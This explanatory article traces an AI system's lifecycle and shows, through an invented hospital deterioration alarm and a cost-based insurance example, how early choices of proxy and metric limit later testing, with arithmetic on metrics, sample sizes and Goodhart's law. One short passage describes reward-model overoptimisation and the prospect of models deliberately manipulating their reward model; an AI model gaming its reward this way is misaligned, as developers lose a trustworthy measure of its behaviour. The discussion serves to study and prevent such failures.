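# The lifecycle of AI systems: how early choices of metric limit later testing, and who is responsible at each stage

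## The stages of an AI system's life

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer system that works out from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, recommendation, text or decision. Its lifecycle runs from the first plan until its owner takes it out of use. Standards for the AI lifecycle adapt earlier international standards that followed software and machinery from conception to disposal. The lifecycle divides fairly naturally into seven *lifecycle stages*: design, data, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and retirement. The stages overlap, and teams go back and repeat them.

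People at each stage work with what people at earlier stages produced. Those who collect the data start from a written goal, those who train the model start from the data, and testers often have only the model, more of the same data and a metric that somebody chose at the start. A choice made in a project's first weeks can therefore limit what testers can find out a year later, and it can be hard to say afterwards whose mistake it was.

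In this example, a company wants to sell hospitals an alarm program that reads each ward patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results every hour, estimates the chance that the patient will soon become dangerously ill, and pages a nurse if the chance is high. (Hospitals use programs of this kind, but this one and its numbers are invented.) The company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation or person that uses the system in its own work. Many legal duties depend on this distinction, though one organisation can be both. For example, a hospital that pays a contractor to write the alarm and then runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

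### From design to retirement

At the design stage, the team decides what the alarm is for and how to tell whether it works. The alarm is concerned with deterioration, meaning that a patient's body is starting to fail and the patient needs help soon. Deterioration is a *construct*, something the designers care about but cannot observe directly, so they use a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure. An obvious proxy, available in hospital records, is whether staff moved the patient to intensive care within the next 24 hours. If the team trains the model to predict that event, the event is also the model's *target variable*. Inputs can be proxies too. For example, a recorded diagnosis is a proxy for an illness, but some patients with the illness are never diagnosed.

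The team also picks a *success metric*, the number it uses to decide whether the system is good enough. For example, the metric might be the share of intensive-care transfers that the alarm flagged in advance, with a cap on false alarms because an alarm that sounded constantly would flag every transfer. The *acceptance threshold* is the value this metric must reach before the system goes on to the next stage, say 80%. It is different from the alarm's own cut-off, which is the risk score above which the pager sounds. The US Food and Drug Administration's chart *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations* already lists evaluation metrics under planning and design.

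The design stage produces a written goal with requirements for the next stage. Many people may take part in design. *Appendix A* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework lists roles that include domain experts, data scientists, product managers, funders, lawyers and members of the communities that the system will affect.

The data team then decides which patients, years and measurements to include, and how to record the target variable for each case. Much of this follows from the goal. Because the target is a transfer, the team needs transfer times, but may see no reason to keep the nurses' written notes or to find out whether patients who stayed on the ward deteriorated. The team also needs a rule for recording patients who died before they could be transferred. Data engineers do most of this work, with help from clinicians or paid annotators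 when labelling requires judgement. They pass on the labelled data, usually split into separate parts. For example, Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, divide an imagined set of 1,000 loan records into 600 for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for a final test.

In the training stage, machine-learning engineers choose a type of model and an objective function, a formula that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model until the error on the training records is small. The engineers try several versions and keep the best. The procedure checks predictions only against the recorded target, so the model learns to predict transfers, and its predictions reflect the habits of the doctors who order them. This stage produces a trained model and, ideally, notes on what the engineers tried.

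Evaluation involves several kinds of check. *Verification* means checking that the system meets its written specification, for example that a new score appears every hour for each patient on the ward and that the alarm flags 80% of the transfers in the test records. *Validation* means checking that the system serves its intended purpose in its setting, which in this case is to help nurses on a busy ward reach patients who are getting worse sooner. *External validation* means testing the finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it, such as records from a hospital in another city. People who did not build the model usually run this test. Confusingly, engineers also use "validation data" for the 100 records for comparing candidates. The evaluation stage produces a test report. NIST's *Audience* (2023), another part of the same framework, recommends separating the people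 who verify and validate a model from those who build it.

A hypothetical example shows what such a report can miss. Of 1,000 patients, 50 deteriorate. Staff move 40 of them to intensive care, and the other ten stay on the ward because no bed is free or because they and their doctors have decided against a transfer. The alarm flags 36 of the 40 and two of the ten. It passes with 90% (36/40) on the success metric, which counts only transfers, but would have failed with 76% (38/50) if measured against all 50 deteriorations. The testers cannot calculate the second figure because the records list the ten patients only as "no transfer", so the two correct warnings count as false alarms. Independent testers with the same records would also get 90%.

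In the deployment stage, the hospital connects the alarm to its records, sets the cut-off, trains the nurses and decides who must answer a page. Software integrators, clinical managers and the hospital's compliance staff do most of this, and they hand on a working system with instructions. *Release* is a narrower term for the point when a developer first makes a system available to people outside its organisation. The company's trials on stored records come before release, while a pilot on one ward of a customer's hospital comes after it.

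Monitoring produces usage logs, incident reports and new outcome data, and the hospital's operators usually share the work with the provider. They decide whether to leave the alarm unchanged, adjust it, retrain it or stop using it. Among other things, they look for *drift*, a change over time in the data or setting that makes an unchanged model perform differently. The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) distinguishes data drift, where the incoming data change, from concept drift, where the desired output changes. Data drift occurs if the hospital starts to admit older patients. Concept drift occurs if it opens a new unit for moderately ill patients who would once have gone to intensive care, because the same vital signs then lead to a different recorded outcome.

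*Retirement*, or decommissioning, means taking the system out of use and dealing with its data, its records and whatever depends on it. Other programs may read the alarm's score, or the night rota may have one nurse fewer because the alarm was there. Hospital managers or the provider usually decide to retire the system, and records staff have to decide what to keep, since a later investigator may want the test report. ISO/IEC (2023), a separate standard on data, lists data decommissioning and system decommissioning as different final stages.

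### How official bodies divide the lifecycle

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, divided an AI system's life into four phases in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The first phase covered planning, data and model-building, and retirement appeared only as a possible decision. The May 2024 revision has seven phases, the last of which is retirement. The wording is influential, since the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD definition.

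NIST adapted its diagram of the AI lifecycle from earlier OECD work. lmodel's *AiLifecycleStageEnum*, a machine-readable transcription of that diagram, lists six stages. Among the international standards, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), defines the vocabulary and names the stages, while ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) describes the work within them as processes.

| Stage | OECD, 2024 revision | lmodel transcription of NIST | ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO/IEC 5338 (processes) | FDA |
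|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Plan and design | Plan and design | Inception; design and development | Requirements definition | Planning and design |
| Data | Collect and process data | Collect and process data | No separate stage | AI data engineering | Data collection and management |
| Training | Build models or adapt existing ones | Build and use model | Design and development | Implementation | Model building and tuning |
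| Evaluation | Test, evaluate, verify and validate | Verify and validate | Verification and validation | Verification; validation | Verification and validation |
| Deployment | Make available for use or deploy | Deploy and use | Deployment | Transition | Model deployment |
| Monitoring | Operate and monitor | Operate and monitor | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation | Operation; maintenance; continuous validation | Operations and monitoring; real-world performance evaluation |
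| Retirement | Retire or decommission | None | Retirement | Disposal | None |

The OECD and both ISO/IEC standards include retirement, as does the Australian government's *AI system lifecycle*, whose stages are close to the seven used here. The FDA chart and NIST's diagram do not, although NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to have procedures for phasing systems out safely as part of general governance. (NIST is revising the framework.) A team using either chart can still plan for retirement, but neither chart includes a step for deciding who keeps the training data.

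### Why the stages form loops

Diagrams of the lifecycle tend to be circular because teams return to earlier stages. If testers find that the alarm misses patients with kidney disease, for example, the team goes back to the data stage to get more records of such patients. ISO/IEC 5338 prescribes no fixed order, so stages can repeat, or run at the same time or in reverse order. Each stage can have entry and exit criteria, which can include an acceptance threshold. Different organisations can also be responsible for different stages. The company may buy its records from one firm and rent its computing from another, so the people who discover a problem may have no power to send the work back.

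A second feedback loop arises in the hospital. If the alarm works, a nurse comes early, the patient recovers on the ward, and the record reads "no transfer". When the company retrains the model on the new records the next year, patients with the same warning signs look safe. Suresh and Guttag argue more generally that decisions influenced by a model change the world from which people later collect data. In their example, a factory measures work quality by counting errors. Managers who watch one site more closely find more errors there, which seems to justify watching it even more closely. Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can make this kind of problem worse unless the team records what staff did after each alarm.

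### How general-purpose models differ

The alarm has only one task, unlike a foundation model. A draft amendment to the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example, and their lifecycle has the same stages, arranged rather differently.

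Training comes in at least two rounds. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word fragment from the preceding text. The next fragment is the target variable, and since the text already contains these labels, nobody has to annotate it. Hardly anyone wants the next fragment for its own sake. In further training, the developer adjusts the model with example answers, people's ratings of its replies, or automatic checks such as whether a piece of code runs. This round relies heavily on proxies again, because a rater's approval stands in for a construct such as helpfulness or honesty.

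The developer's staff may then use the model for their daily work well before release. During this internal use, the system is in operation and can do damage while evaluation is still going on. Developers often release the model in steps, first to a few outside testers, then to some customers, then to the public. They then update it frequently, so customers may soon be using a different version from the one described in a test report.

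If the alarm company builds its next product on somebody else's language model, to read the nurses' notes, it inherits design, data and training decisions made by people who may never have thought about hospital wards. The 2024 OECD wording, which mentions adapting existing models, allows for this. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* warns that deployers of a pre-trained model may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the developer did not anticipate. General test scores are of limited help in finding those risks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST published a draft method for organisations to build evaluations around their own test objectives. When the model's developer retires an old version, the alarm company has to test again on a new one, even if nothing was wrong with its own product.

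### Where errors enter and where they show

Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of harm and place each at a point in the lifecycle. They call all seven "bias", mainly to follow earlier usage, and acknowledge that the categories overlap. They argue that "the data are biased" is too vague a diagnosis to act on. In their opening example, a researcher's heart-attack model misses too many women, and it improves when she adds records of more women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring model that rates women poorly, but it fails. The heart-attack model had too few examples of women, while the hiring model had learned from unfair human ratings, so adding more of the same ratings could not help.

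They write the process more exactly as a chain of functions. *X* and *Y* are the constructs, here a patient's true condition and true deterioration. A sampling function *s* selects patients from the population. Two measuring functions, *r* and *t*, turn the constructs into recorded proxies *X′* and *Y′*. Training produces a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*, although the designers wanted one from *X* to *Y*. An evaluation function *k* computes the metric, and a final function *h* represents what people do with the output in practice. Collecting more records changes *s* but not *t*, and the problem in the hiring case was *t*.

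The table places each source of harm where Suresh and Guttag do, restated in terms of the seven stages. The alarm examples and the last column are inferences from that placement, as their work deals more with where harm arises than with when a team would notice it.

| Source of harm | Enters at | In the hospital alarm | First visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Data, from the world as it is | Patients from poor districts arrive sicker, so the model treats an address as a danger sign | At design, to someone who knows the history; otherwise in use |
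| Representation bias | Design or data | The records include few pregnant patients | Evaluation, if testers report that group separately; otherwise monitoring |
| Measurement bias | Design (choice of proxy) and data | Transfers stand in for deterioration | Usually monitoring |
| Aggregation bias | Training | One model serves children and adults, whose normal pulse rates differ | Evaluation by age group |
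| Learning bias | Training | Engineers shrink the model to fit a bedside monitor and it gets worse on rare illnesses | Evaluation by illness |
| Evaluation bias | Evaluation | All the test records come from one teaching hospital | External validation, or monitoring elsewhere |
| Deployment bias | Deployment | Doctors treat a low score as a reason to send patients home | A pilot, or monitoring |

The examples that Suresh and Guttag collect from other researchers give some support to these categories. In an example of representation bias, about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, came from the United States and 1% from China, and models trained on it did worse on certain pictures from under-sampled countries such as Pakistan and India. In an example of evaluation bias, images of dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks,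 so developers could score well on both while their products failed badly on those women. This bias stayed hidden until researchers tested the group separately. The examples do not show how common each source is. Drift has no category of its own, and a population that has changed since the data were collected comes under representation bias.

Measurement bias is difficult for testers to detect. The usual safeguard is to test the model on records held back from training, but those records went through the same function *t* as the training records, so the test labels contain the same error. Breaking the results down by age or sex does not remove it. Clinicians could reread a few hundred charts and mark which patients had really deteriorated, whether or not they were transferred, so that testers could check the target against their judgments. Somebody has to request that review and pay for it,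 though, and NIST notes that test planning can begin as early as the design stage, when the team has only just chosen to count transfers.

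## Theory of how an early metric limits later tests

An early choice of metric can limit later tests in four main ways. The recorded target may differ from the construct it is meant to represent, and a test against the target cannot detect the difference. The summary metric may hide the errors that matter most. The test set may contain too few cases of the kind the system gets wrong. Once a team has used a measure to train or choose a system, that measure becomes less useful for testing it. Simple arithmetic can demonstrate each problem and help show which early choices a team can still reverse.

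### Error in the proxy

Suppose that a health insurer wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most. Its records contain what each patient's care cost, but not how much care each patient needed, so the team uses cost as a proxy for need. Patients in group A get all the care they need. Patients in group B, who live far from a clinic or cannot take time off work, get only 70% of it. If need means what full care would cost, then

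cost = need × access,

where access is 1 for group A and 0.7 for group B.

Suppose also that the team's model predicts cost perfectly. Testers who compare its predictions with recorded costs will find no error in either group, this year or, if access stays the same, next year. But a predicted cost of $7,000 means a need of $7,000 in group A and $10,000 in group B (7,000/0.7). At equal scores, patients in group B need 43% more care (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). If the insurer offers the programme to everyone who scores above $7,000, a group A patient with a need of $7,500 will qualify, but a group B patient with a need of $9,000 will not, because their score is only $6,300. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses real American care programmes that used cost in this way.

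The metric can also lead the team to choose the wrong model. A rival model might use only clinical measurements, which show a patient's need exactly but nothing about access. If the two groups are the same size and have the same needs, its best prediction of cost is 0.85 × need, since average access is 0.85. This model ranks patients perfectly by need, which is what the insurer wanted. But its cost predictions are too low for group A and too high for group B, both by 15% of need, so it scores worse than the first model on the success metric. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives more general conditions under which leaving out a predictor improves predictions of the true outcome.

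Random errors, such as clerks occasionally mistyping the costs, would do much less harm because they would largely cancel out over thousands of records. The larger harm comes from errors that correlate with something the model can observe, such as an address. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proves for linear regression that such errors produce systematic disparities and make predictions of the true outcome less accurate.

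The remedy for an error in a label depends on the kind of error. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) distinguishes a construct gap, where the label represents a different concept (cost instead of need), from label measurement bias, where the label represents the right concept but the measurements are worse for some groups. A better instrument would correct label measurement bias but not the construct gap, because even more accurate bills would still measure cost instead of need.

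Testers who don't know the true outcomes can still calculate how wrong their results might be. In the ward example from the previous section, staff moved 40 of 50 deteriorating patients to intensive care, and the alarm flagged 36 of the 40. Suppose the testers suspect that the records omit ten deteriorations, but don't know which patients were missed. The alarm may have flagged anywhere from none to all of those ten, so the true detection rate is between 72% (36/50) and 92% (46/50). The actual rate was 76%.

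*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives bounds of this kind for COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The records contain only rearrests, so people who reoffend without being caught count as not having reoffended. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Some critics attributed this to the groups' different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues therefore supposed that 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, which would make the two groups' true rates equal. In most of the possible scenarios, the differences in error rates were even larger than those in the records. Such calculations can show how much hidden error would overturn a finding, but the actual amount still has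 to be assumed.

### Checking a proxy against its construct

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They ask whether a measure has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach brought together seven aspects of construct validity for use with computer systems. The last column applies them to the hospital alarm.

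| Aspect | Question | For transfers as a measure of deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes, since transferred patients are usually very ill |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, since some patients deteriorate on the ward |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with well-tested measures of the same construct? | Compare transfers with doctors' judgments of the charts |
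| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up other things? | Check whether transfers rise when more beds are free |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Check whether it predicts later organ failure |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already believe about the construct? | Check whether patients with serious infections have more transfers |
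| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Check whether wards with few beds look safe and lose nurses |

Jacobs and Wallach also want measurements to be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of an unchanged thing give similar results. They give the example of an experienced New York teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

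They treat validity as a matter of degree and warn that agreement between two measures can give a false sense of security. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores that also count arrests. Two hospital alarms would agree for the same reason if both were trained to predict transfers.

Most of these checks require data other than the target variable, such as charts, bed counts or later illnesses. In the insurance example, testers could find the 43% gap by comparing the health of patients with equal scores, but only if someone had kept health records. A team that collects only the data used to calculate its metric may not have those records.

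*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the scheme to using one language model to judge another's answers. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on AI agents, evaluators still pay limited attention to construct validity.

### The choice of summary number

Even with perfect labels, the team must still decide how to summarise the results. Suppose 10,000 patients pass through the wards, 2% of them deteriorate, and the records correctly show which ones. The alarm has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning it sounds for 80% of the patients who deteriorate, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning it stays silent for 90% of those who do not.

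| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorates | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Patient does not deteriorate | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |

The working alarm's accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 89.8% (8,980/10,000). An alarm that never sounds correctly classifies all 9,800 patients who stay well, so its accuracy is 98%. A team that chose accuracy as its success metric and 95% as its acceptance threshold would reject the working alarm and accept the one that never sounds.

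Whether 160 catches are worth 980 false alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends a measure called net benefit, which requires the hospital to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one patient. If it would accept up to nine, each false alarm counts as a ninth of a catch, and the net benefit is 160 − 980/9, or about 51 catches per 10,000 patients. An alarm that never sounds scores 0, and paging a nurse for every patient scores 200 − 9,800/9, or about −889. If the hospital would accept only four false alarms per catch, its alarm scores 160 − 980/4 = −85, and the hospital would be better off without it. The alarm breaks even at about six false alarms per catch.

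The proportion of patients in the test set who have the disease also affects how many of a program's alarms are false. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe an FDA-cleared program that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of the scans contain such a clot, its accuracy is 95%, but 63% of its alarms are false. They note that studies for regulatory approval commonly use a sample in which about half the patients have the disease, which keeps the studies small. At the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 5% of the alarms in such a study would be false.

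Specialists disagree about what to use instead of accuracy. For rare conditions, Klontzas and colleagues strongly recommend F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and leaves out patients who correctly got no alarm. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their criteria. These were that a model with the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and that a measure should either ignore the harm errors do or weigh it properly. The clot detector's F1 of only 53% would have been a useful warning. But a hospital can't use F1 to decide whether six false alarms for each clot caught are too many, because F1 can be calculated without deciding how much harm a false alarm does. Net benefit seems the better choice for deciding whether to accept a system.

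Van Calster and colleagues also show that a poor metric can penalise an improvement. They tested a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant on data from 894 women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. Adjusting the probabilities to correct this improved every measure that only the correct probabilities can optimise, but made accuracy and F1 markedly worse. A team that judged success by accuracy would have rejected the correction.

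### The number of cases

The 10,000 patients include 200 who deteriorate, enough to estimate the alarm's overall sensitivity to within about six percentage points. But suppose 5% of the patients have kidney disease and deteriorate as often as everyone else. The test set then contains only about ten patients with kidney disease who deteriorate. If the alarm catches eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in this group runs from about 44% to 97%. Even if its true sensitivity in this group were only 60%, it would catch eight or more out of ten about one time in six.

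Overall sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the alarm works for patients with kidney disease. An alarm that missed all ten of these patients but caught 80% of the other 190 would have an overall sensitivity of 76% (152/200) and would pass an acceptance threshold of 75%.

Testers need roughly 250 cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points. Across the whole hospital, that means records of about 12,500 patients. To find 250 cases among patients with kidney disease, they would need about 250,000 ordinary records, or 12,500 records collected specifically from such patients. A data team that planned only for the overall metric would have had no reason to collect those extra records.

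Measuring rare failures takes still larger tests. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

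Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it applies to subgroups too. If 5% of those 30,000 trials involve patients with kidney disease, the test has only 1,500 trials for that group and can rule out only rates above 1 in 500. The trials must also be independent. Hourly readings from 300 patients over 100 hours make 30,000 readings, but one unusual patient affects 100 of them.

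A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out for medical trials. If their checks catch only half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n* and they need 60,000 trials. No number of trials will reveal a kind of failure that their metric does not register.

### Optimisation and Goodhart's law

Suppose engineers build 50 versions of the alarm, each of which catches 80% of deteriorating patients in the long run, and test them on the same 200 cases. Luck alone will give the scores a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2/200)). If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 50 will score about 86%. On 200 new cases it would probably fall back to about 80%, which is why careful teams hold back a final test set. But each time they change the model after seeing its results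 on that set, they are using the set to choose between versions too.

New cases correct for luck but not for a bad proxy, because their labels contain the same error as the old ones.

These are examples of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It uses *G* for the true goal and *M* for the measure that people use in its place.

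In the *regressional* variant, *M* = *G* + noise, so people who select for a high *M* select partly for a high *G* and partly for lucky errors. Candidates with higher scores are still better on average, but by less than their scores suggest. If *G* and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate that scores four points above average will on average be only two points better in reality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that it is also the easiest to allow for, because people can use Bayesian statistics to work out how much to discount a high score.

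The *extremal* variant occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. The people who chose the measure may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line to part of a curve, or conditions may differ at the extremes. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the hospital, a warning six hours ahead may be more useful than one two hours ahead, but an alarm tuned to sound two days ahead may send nurses to patients who have nothing wrong with them yet.

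In the *causal* variant, someone's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests on which the same students tend to do well. If a teacher trains the class in general test-taking skills, scores may rise, but a good result on one test becomes a weaker sign of a good result on the other. The teacher could also simply change the marks. Hospital managers would do something similar if they ordered doctors to transfer every patient for whom the alarm sounded. Nearly all transfers would then follow an alarm, whether or not any patient benefited.

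In the *adversarial* variant, someone else has different aims. In one form, that person knows how the choice will be made and prepares for it. For example, a supplier might tune its alarm to the patients in a public test set that hospitals use to compare products. In the other form, the people in charge create the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

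*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that Goodhart's original law does not seem to have been about the regressional effect. The second objection is fair as a point about the name, but it is still useful to separate the regressional effect from the others when planning tests. New data and a discount can deal with much of it, whereas the other variants require a better measure or a change in what people do.

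Developers of language models run into the same problem when they train a separate reward model to imitate people's ratings of answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and further training then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, its experiments probably did not capture adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

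More optimisation is not always harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that its effect depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. When such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher eventually stops helping the goal (which they call weak Goodhart) or harms it (strong Goodhart). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal varies more at the extremes than the gap does and optimisation keeps helping.

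For example, suppose one in every 1,000 candidate alarms has a software bug that gives it a perfect test score although it detects nothing. A team that tries ten candidates has a 1% chance of including a buggy one and will probably pick a good alarm. A team that tries 100,000 will find about 100 buggy candidates at the top of its list. The wider search leads to a worse choice, and the team can't tell this from the test scores alone.

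A second measure can warn developers that a proxy metric has stopped tracking the goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning models, follows the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward during training. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below is the warning sign. Before training starts, developers need to arrange a way to measure the true reward for at least a sample of answers.

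### Which early choices a team can reverse

How much an early mistake matters depends partly on what it costs to undo.

| Repair | Early choices it can correct | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore stored outputs | Summary number, acceptance threshold, alarm cut-off | Each patient's risk score and outcome |
| Relabel data | Target variable, rules for unclear cases | Full charts, or another record free of the proxy's error |
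| Collect new data | Missing groups, too few cases, an overused test set | Time, money and access to suitable patients |
| None | Events that nobody logged, outcomes of treatments not given | Not recoverable |

Rescoring takes little work if the team kept the risk scores. Van Calster and colleagues calculated all 32 of their measures from the same stored predictions for 894 women. A team that recorded only whether the alarm sounded can still calculate accuracy or F1, but it cannot find out what a different cut-off would have done.

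Relabelling takes more work, and the team has to choose which records to reread. In the earlier ward example, ten of the 960 patients without a transfer had deteriorated. If clinicians reread 300 of those charts at random, they would expect to find about three of the ten, too few for a good estimate. If they read only the charts of patients for whom the alarm had sounded, they would save time but find only two of the ten, because the alarm missed the other eight.

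To correct the labels by calculation instead, teams would need information that the cost records do not contain. In the insurance example, anyone who knew the access figures could divide group B's costs by 0.7 to get its needs exactly. Without those figures, low costs in group B fit equally well with poor access and with good health. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) sets out a general method for recovering a true outcome from a biased record. The method needs other measurements that the source of the bias did not affect.

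*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. The model underestimated the risk for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The researchers could build a better label because everyone in the data had also had a blood test. If only people whose doctors already suspected diabetes had taken the test, the results would have had much the same gaps as the diagnoses.

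New data can correct the make-up of a sample, but a hospital may need years to see the 12,500 patients with kidney disease. A team that wants to know how the alarm performed before the hospital changed its admissions policy has to rely on old records, because new data would cover only the period after the change.

Some information cannot be recovered, such as nurses' notes that the hospital has deleted or a blood pressure reading that the monitor never stored. Other information never existed. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that records contain only the outcome of the action people took. If a doctor moves a patient to intensive care, no chart will ever show what would have happened on the ward. A randomised trial can estimate such effects on average, but someone has to set it up before doctors make the decisions.

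Teams tend to argue most about which summary number to use, though that choice is often the easiest to reverse. Some of that effort would be better spent deciding what data to store, particularly the risk scores, the original charts and at least one measure of the outcome that does not depend on the proxy. Teams often have little say in this, however, because data scientists usually have to build their targets from existing data, as *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found.

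### The case for fixing metrics in advance

People who choose a metric after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes the system look good. This is an argument against choosing metrics late, even though early metrics cause trouble and the team knows more later. Suppose a useless system has a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests by luck. The chance that it fails them all is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it passes at least one about 40% of the time. With 20 tests, it passes at least one about 64% of the time. A team that reports only its best result could easily mistake a lucky pass for evidence that the system works.

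Real metrics are rarely independent. If all ten were nearly the same, the chance would stay close to 5%, and it cannot exceed 50% (10 × 5%) however they are related. Even so, the calculation is a good reason to write down, before anyone sees the results, which metric will decide acceptance and what value the system must reach.

A team can fix its acceptance rule early and still calculate as many other metrics as it likes to search for problems. Looking at many results is dangerous when passing on any one of them is enough for acceptance. When testers use extra metrics to look for faults, the main risk is that a good system will fail one of them by chance, and the team can deal with that by testing again on new cases.

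Evaluators can make a metric harder to game by keeping some of its details secret or undecided. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, writes mainly about people who respond to incentives, and observes that they cannot easily game a metric they do not know. Choosing the metric afterwards has the same advantage, but it can be unfair and lets evaluators justify a decision they have already made. As a compromise, Manheim suggests that evaluators announce a set of measures in advance and afterwards decide only which to drop or how to weight them, perhaps with an uninvolved third party making the choice. School examinations work in a similar way, since students know the subject but not the questions. An AI team could likewise publish its metric and acceptance threshold but keep the test cases from the engineers. Manheim also suggests treating a metric as a standard to reach rather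 than a number to maximize, which reduces the pressure that leads to Goodhart effects.

Choosing a metric early makes a lucky pass less likely, but it doesn't help if the metric is a bad proxy. The insurer's cost model would pass its test every time, even if the team had committed to that test before collecting any data. A team that finds such a fault should change the metric, explain why, and run the new test on data that nobody has used to develop the system. If it wants to try ten new metrics and accept a pass on any of them, it can set each threshold so that a useless system has a 0.5% chance of passing, which keeps the overall chance of a false pass at about 5%.

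## Experiments that change the target or the test

Arithmetic can show that a poor proxy could hide an error, but not how large the error is in a real system. To measure that, researchers keep most of a system unchanged and change one part: the quantity the model predicts, the behaviour that training rewards, or the test used to judge whether the output is good enough.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

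Large American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

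Outside researchers seldom learn what a commercial algorithm predicts. In this case they had the algorithm's inputs, target variable and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with the patients' later health records, so they could check the same scores against two different outcomes.

They asked whether Black and white patients with the same score went on to have the same average outcome. If *R* is the score and *Y* is the outcome, the algorithm is unbiased in this sense when

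E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white].

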